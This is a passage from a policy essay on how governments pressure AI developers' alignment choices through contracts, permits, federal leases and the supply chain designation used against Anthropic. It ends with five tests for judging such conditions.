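In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to its purchases, and Congress had given the job of enforcing labour law to a federal agency. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts authority required contractors on a harbour clean-up to accept a labour agreement with the unions. The Court allowed this because the authority was acting as any owner might to get one project finished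 without strikes.

California's planned bias certifications look more like *Boston Harbor* if they cover only the products the state buys, and more like *Gould* if they cover everything a vendor sells. Governor Newsom's idea of avoiding companies that courts have ruled against on privacy or civil liberties is close to the Wisconsin blacklist in *Gould*, since the violations don't have to involve California's contracts.

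The resemblance matters little for now. Wisconsin lost because Congress had already regulated labour relations in detail, and no comparable federal law covers bias in AI models. Trump generally can't override state law with an executive order alone, and the federal AI law he has asked for would exempt states' own purchases.

### Permits and federal leases

The law on building permits starts from property rights. If a government took a strip of someone's land for a public path, it would have to pay the owner. Courts therefore watch for officials who, instead of paying, demand the strip in return for a permit.

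In *Nollan* (1987), a California commission told a couple they could replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court ruled that a permit condition must have a real connection to the harm the project would cause. In *Dolan* (1994), a case over the expansion of an Oregon hardware store, the Court added that the condition must be roughly proportionate to that harm. In *Koontz* (2013), it extended both rules to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the owner won't agree to the condition.

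A county could therefore ask a data centre company to pay for widening a road that trucks serving the site would use heavily, but not for rebuilding every road in the county. A demand that the company's chatbot be neutral would fail the test of connection, because a chatbot's opinions don't affect traffic, noise or water.

But a court might not apply that test to such a demand. The three cases protect owners from demands for land or money, and a promise about a chatbot's answers is neither. A developer could argue that the cost of retraining amounts to a demand for money, but *Koontz* concerned payments that the government could not have taken without compensation. The developer would do better to rely on the First Amendment and on the permit statute, which normally lists what an official may consider.

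Federal leases fit even less well, because a tenant who leases Energy Department land at Oak Ridge isn't asking permission to use its own property. The department can therefore bargain over matters that a county could not raise, though free speech law still limits what it can ask. President Biden applied his testing terms to every model run or stored at a federal site. If a later administration attached a neutrality condition in the same way, it would cover models that serve customers all over the country, and the government would struggle to argue that it was only managing its own land.

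### Why a developer may not sue

No one appears to have challenged the neutrality order itself in court. Senator Edward Markey called it unconstitutional and urged companies to fight it, according to *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. But the order instructs agencies, so a developer may suffer no clear injury until it loses a sale or has to change its model.

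Suing early also carries a legal risk. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, although most of the justices thought Texas was wrong about the platforms' main feeds. The Fourth Circuit, in its ruling on diversity certifications, was similarly reluctant to rule against an order before officials applied it. A developer would have a much better case if an official had rejected its model over a particular answer and said so in an email.

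Officials might not leave such evidence. Tillipman distinguishes between a minimum requirement, which every bidder must meet, and a preference, which earns a bidder a better score. A bidder can challenge a published requirement before the government awards the contract. But if an evaluator gives the bidder's model slightly lower marks for "objectivity", the bidder may never learn how much its alignment choices counted. Secret tests would make this worse, because even a company that challenged the published terms might never see the standard behind them.

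A company also has to be willing to sue its customer. Tillipman observes that the federal government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to more business, and that contractors fight over terms but rarely walk away. In June 2026, for example, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for testing advanced models before release, and OpenAI promised within days to take part. In a memorandum issued about the same time, he directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. The memorandum also covers firms that serve those agencies only as subcontractors.

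Trade associations can speak for members that want to stay anonymous, as TechNet and three others did in the Anthropic case. Plaintiffs with less to fear can also act faster. Several states challenged the vaccine mandate partly because their public universities held federal contracts, and a judge in Georgia blocked it nationwide within three months. But few state universities sell language models to the federal government, so states may not be able to challenge the neutrality order in the same way.

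Winning a lawsuit can also bring little relief. The National Rifle Association sued New York's regulator in 2018 and won in the Supreme Court six years later. In 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. An AI developer would replace a disputed model many times during a seven-year case.

Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* adds that striking down one order achieves little if officials can reissue the same demand in a new form. It proposes that courts require the government to identify a law that clearly authorises any use of discretionary power that burdens speech. A developer could then win without proving what an official was thinking, which was the hardest part of Anthropic's case. The requirement would not help a developer that changed its model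 after a private phone call, because there would be no order for a court to review.

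## Whether these pressures undermine developers' independent choices

A condition can be lawful and still be unwise. The case for keeping officials out of developers' alignment choices runs roughly like this:

1. Models that very many people use should not take their values from the government of the day.
2. Conditions on contracts and infrastructure let the government set those values.
3. Developers cannot freely refuse the conditions.
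4. The conditions therefore undermine an independence that is useful to the public.

A developer chooses independently if it can decide what its model should value, give its reasons and keep to the decision when an official objects. This independence matters to the public because people ask chatbots about their own government. Someone who wants to know whether a new tariff has raised food prices can't rely on an answer that the officials behind the tariff helped to shape.

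### Who should settle contested values

Somebody has to choose a model's values, and an elected government may have a better claim to do so than a private company. Supporters of military control over military AI argue this most forcefully. Thayer thinks those "most accountable to the American people", not companies seeking profit, should set the terms of war. His think tank, AFPI, adds that control over operations "can't rest with a private permission structure". It holds that once a company's product becomes part of national security work, the government may treat the company's claim to a veto as a supply chain concern.

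Supporters of the neutrality order have a similar complaint about civilian chatbots. They believe developers had already put progressive politics into their models without asking anyone, so the order only removes an existing slant.

The objection to governments choosing a model's values is strong for political information and much weaker for weapons and public safety. An elected government plainly has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how its soldiers fight. It has a much weaker claim to decide what a chatbot tells voters about its record, because it gains from a flattering answer. Officials have no comparable interest in a wrong answer about whether a model should help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and legislatures often settle questions of that kind. Winning an election, though, gives a government no mandate from the model's users abroad.

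Developers already answer to investors, staff and large customers, so they may not have much independence to lose. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense shows how quickly such pressure can work. The two sides negotiated it in a few days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). The pressure came from employees and users, none of them elected. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. By 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an added limit on domestic surveillance.

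These pressures differ from a government's because they conflict with one another. A bank may want a cautious model and a novelist a frank one, and a large developer can do without either customer. Rival developers also balance these demands differently, which gives users a choice. A government can push every developer in the same direction, and it can investigate or exclude a company that resists. The goal should be to protect a market in which no single party dominates these decisions. By that standard, an investor or cloud company with comparable power would be just as worrying.

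### Whether the public's model changes

The terms now in force mostly do not require developers to change their general models. Under OMB's memo, agencies ask vendors for documents, and GSA's October clause calls for reasonable efforts at factual accuracy. A developer can meet most other requests with a system prompt or a separate government version. Researchers have measured a slight political shift to the right in some models, but they have not linked it to the order.

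The wording still gives officials some discretion, since GSA has the right to test for undefined "ideological content." This falls short of a sensible standard from Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand the requirements.

The military may also want more than its contract term suggests. In his January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks "usage policy constraints" can reasonably include filters and a model's own refusals as well as contract terms. If she is right, the department wants models with different dispositions. A developer could still supply these as separate models, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

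Even if a separate version for government protects the public's chatbot, the values of an agency's model can affect people who have never used it, for example if the agency uses it to assess asylum claims or search location records. The argument about widely used models doesn't cover these people. They need laws on what the agency may do, because a developer's independence helps them only if the developer happens to object and the agency can't find another supplier.

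Officials have therefore gained some ways to pressure developers to change the general model, but nobody has shown that they have used them to do so. Their leverage is a good reason to watch the tests and private requests closely, but it doesn't support the claim that the government already sets the values of the chatbots most people use.

### Losing a contract and losing a market

Some of the clearest objections to Anthropic's exclusion came from writers who favour light regulation and accept that the government may choose its suppliers. One is Dean Ball, who was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution. Gizmodo reports that he saw nothing wrong with the Pentagon ending its own deals with Anthropic, even if the reason was that the administration considered the company too woke. But he opposed using a supply chain designation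 to stop other companies from dealing with it. He also pointed out that the government had not given the same label to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

In Ball's view, a government may reject a model because of its values, even for political reasons, as long as the decision covers only its own purchases. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, made the same distinction in its brief supporting Anthropic. It said that an agency must consider the ethical limits a vendor puts on its product, and that the department could lawfully have ended its contract with Anthropic. It objected to punishment that reached beyond the department's own purchases. Financial institutions, a national grocery chain and a pharmaceutical company had become reluctant to work with Anthropic. The group argued that taxpayers would also suffer, because agencies could no longer buy Claude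 even when it was the best product available.

R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* calls using the designation against a domestic company after a failed negotiation "without precedent". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) also supports the company but grants that Congress gave the department substantial power over supply chain risks.

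Judge Rita Lin drew a similar distinction in her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Courts give the government extra latitude over its contractors' speech when it acts as their customer. An ordinary customer can stop buying from a company but can't order other firms to stop too. Lin held that the extra latitude did not apply, because the measures against Anthropic used "sovereign power, not contractual power".

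The exclusion's practical reach is harder to establish. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Yet Anthropic forecast in court that it could lose billions of dollars. The statements are compatible because the forecast assumed all the measures would stand, including Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings with the company. Customers could also be scared off without checking what the designation legally required.

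Anthropic's survival is weak evidence that other developers can refuse, because Anthropic had many private customers and a court order. A smaller company that expected the same treatment could sensibly give in before anyone threatened it.

Even a supplier that wants to leave may be unable to. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Ball as saying this would amount to "the quasi-nationalization of a frontier lab".

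Refusing also achieves less if a competitor will accept, because the developer keeps control of its own model but doesn't prevent the use it objects to. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the department "We'll do whatever you want." A refusal has more effect if other developers join it or if it starts a public argument. Anthropic's refusal started one, and OpenAI amended its own terms within days.

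The department can reasonably argue that keeping an unreliable supplier out of military systems is a precaution rather than a punishment, but that argument covers only those systems. CCIA warns that the D.C. Circuit's ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a means of coercing vendors. If the ruling stands, developers will have to consider the risk of designation before they refuse the department.

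### Rules made by contract

Tillipman thinks the quarrel over whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI distracts from a deeper problem. The United States increasingly relies on "regulation by contract", in which deals with individual companies replace public law. These deals involve no public debate, and the parties can rewrite them whenever they like.

OpenAI's amended agreement illustrates the weakness. It provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman points to the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the map includes 40 Americans, the department could say it never intended to monitor them. The department would also be the first to interpret the applicable laws.

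A developer that disagreed would have little chance of stopping the work in time. Under an ordinary federal contract, it usually has to keep performing and claim money afterwards. Under "other transactions", it has only the dispute rights it negotiated. OpenAI's control over its own filters may protect people better than the contract's wording does. But Altman told his staff that these safeguards might "annoy" the government, which he hoped would tolerate them to get the best models.

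Her criticism weakens Thayer's appeal to accountability. Voters can remove a president, but they had no say in terms that an under secretary and a chief executive drafted by email. It also weakens the case for leaving the matter to developers, since a company can drop its red lines as privately as it adopted them. The Center for Constitutional Rights likewise rejects both sides' claims, saying that neither Anthropic nor the department "gets to define for themselves" what counts as safe or lawful AI targeting.

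Other civil liberties groups sided with Anthropic in court. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked to file a brief supporting the company, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) had the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. The D.C. Circuit also heard from Catholic theologians, retired officers and 149 former judges who supported Anthropic, while only Thayer supported the government. This unusually broad opposition to the government did not persuade two of the three judges.

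Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Her case is strong for surveillance and weapons, because a law would bind the government whichever company's model it used. Legislation could make matters worse for chatbots' political answers, because a developer can decline a contract or wait for it to expire but would have to obey a statute. Congress would at least have to vote publicly on the bill to write the neutrality order into law, but passing it would make the order harder for a later president to undo.

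### Buying for safety

Some researchers want governments to use their buying power more, among them Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, who studied state AI contracts. President Biden's short-lived lease terms rested on a similar idea. The idea is appealing because an agency that uses a model to help decide who gets benefits should know how often the model is wrong, and a large buyer can demand test results that no private citizen could get.

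But Trump's neutrality order also used government purchasing to influence models without waiting for Congress. If governments may attach conditions to contracts simply because they want models to have better values, the order would be permissible too, since its supporters sincerely think neutrality is better.

One administration might write a clause that lets officials suspend any model that shows "harmful bias", with the intention of stopping models that mark down women's job applications. The next administration could keep the same wording and decide that an answer mentioning systemic racism is harmful bias against white people.

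Researchers can defend safety terms on narrower grounds. A buyer may reasonably ask for evidence that a product works and doesn't endanger people. Testers with opposite politics should largely agree on whether a model explains how to culture a pathogen. This reasoning supports audit rights, security tests and published error rates. It also supports most of GSA's October clause, because agencies need accurate answers. It supports a fairness term if the agency specifies in advance what it will measure, such as the difference in scores between otherwise identical applications from men and women. It doesn't support giving anyone an open-ended power to punish bias.

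Critics of the neutrality order have already tried to use it in complaints about Grok. They have a fair point, because a rule that officials enforce only against their opponents is worse than one they enforce evenly. But these critics are also asking officials to judge a chatbot's politics, and they may not like how the next officials judge it.

### Five tests for a condition

People who disagree about a condition's aim can still ask the same questions about its form:

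- **Does it stay within what the government buys or hosts?** A condition on an agency's chatbot passes, while one that covers the developer's other customers doesn't.
- **Can the supplier leave without punishment?** Losing the contract doesn't count as punishment, and neither does a duty to help the customer switch to another supplier. Official action that drives away other customers does.
- **Is it even-handed between viewpoints?** The test exempts messages that the government gives in its own name, so a health department may have its chatbot recommend vaccines.
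- **Can both sides check compliance?** They need to know the standard in advance and be able to get the same result.
- **Does someone independent review disputes?** The review also has to come soon enough to matter.

A "yes" is reassuring in every column of the table. For infrastructure, the table uses Biden's lease terms, the only known federal infrastructure conditions that concerned models.

| Measure | Within the purchase or site? | Free to leave? | Even-handed? | Checkable? | Independent review? |
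|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's disclosure rule | Mostly; agencies can also ask about changes made for other governments | Yes | The documents are, but the order behind them names only DEI | Yes for documents, no for neutrality | Yes, through bid challenges and contract claims |
| GSA's October 2026 clause | Formally, though the same model may serve everyone | Yes | Mostly; "ideological content" is undefined | Accuracy largely, ideology not | Yes, but often after the agency has suspended the model |
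| Exclusion of Anthropic | No; it reached other agencies and private dealings | No | Disputed; the two courts disagree about the motive | The contract limits were clear, but the alleged hidden flaws were not | Yes, after weeks or months |
| Biden's lease terms | No; they covered customers elsewhere if the model ran on the site | Yes before building, at great cost afterwards | Mostly; "other significant risks" was open-ended | Testing yes, but there was no pass mark | Untested |
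| California's order | Unclear until the state settles its certifications | Yes | Uncertain; "harmful bias" is undefined | Written safeguards yes, bias not yet | Partly; the state may avoid firms after a court finding |

OMB's disclosure rule interferes least with developers' independent choices. GSA could improve its clause fairly easily by defining ideological content. California's term "harmful bias" is poorly defined, like the federal language that many of the term's supporters dislike.

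The exclusion of Anthropic does worst on these tests, mainly because it is so broad. The department could have ended its agreement, kept Claude out of military systems and left everyone else free to use it. That narrower response would have passed the first two tests and still met the military's need for a dependable supplier. A contract can require a period of notice if commanders object that no supplier should be free to leave in the middle of an operation.

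A developer's freedom to leave deserves the most weight because it limits the harm a bad contract term can do. If the developer risks losing only that contract, a vague or slanted term mainly hurts the agency, which gets fewer and worse offers. But the same term can affect the model everyone uses if the developer could also lose other customers by refusing.

The measures also affect one another, which a table that scores them separately can't show. An official who asks a vendor to tone down its chatbot's answers on systemic racism may be relying only on GSA's mild October clause. But the official doesn't need to mention a supply chain designation, because every vendor saw what happened to Anthropic.
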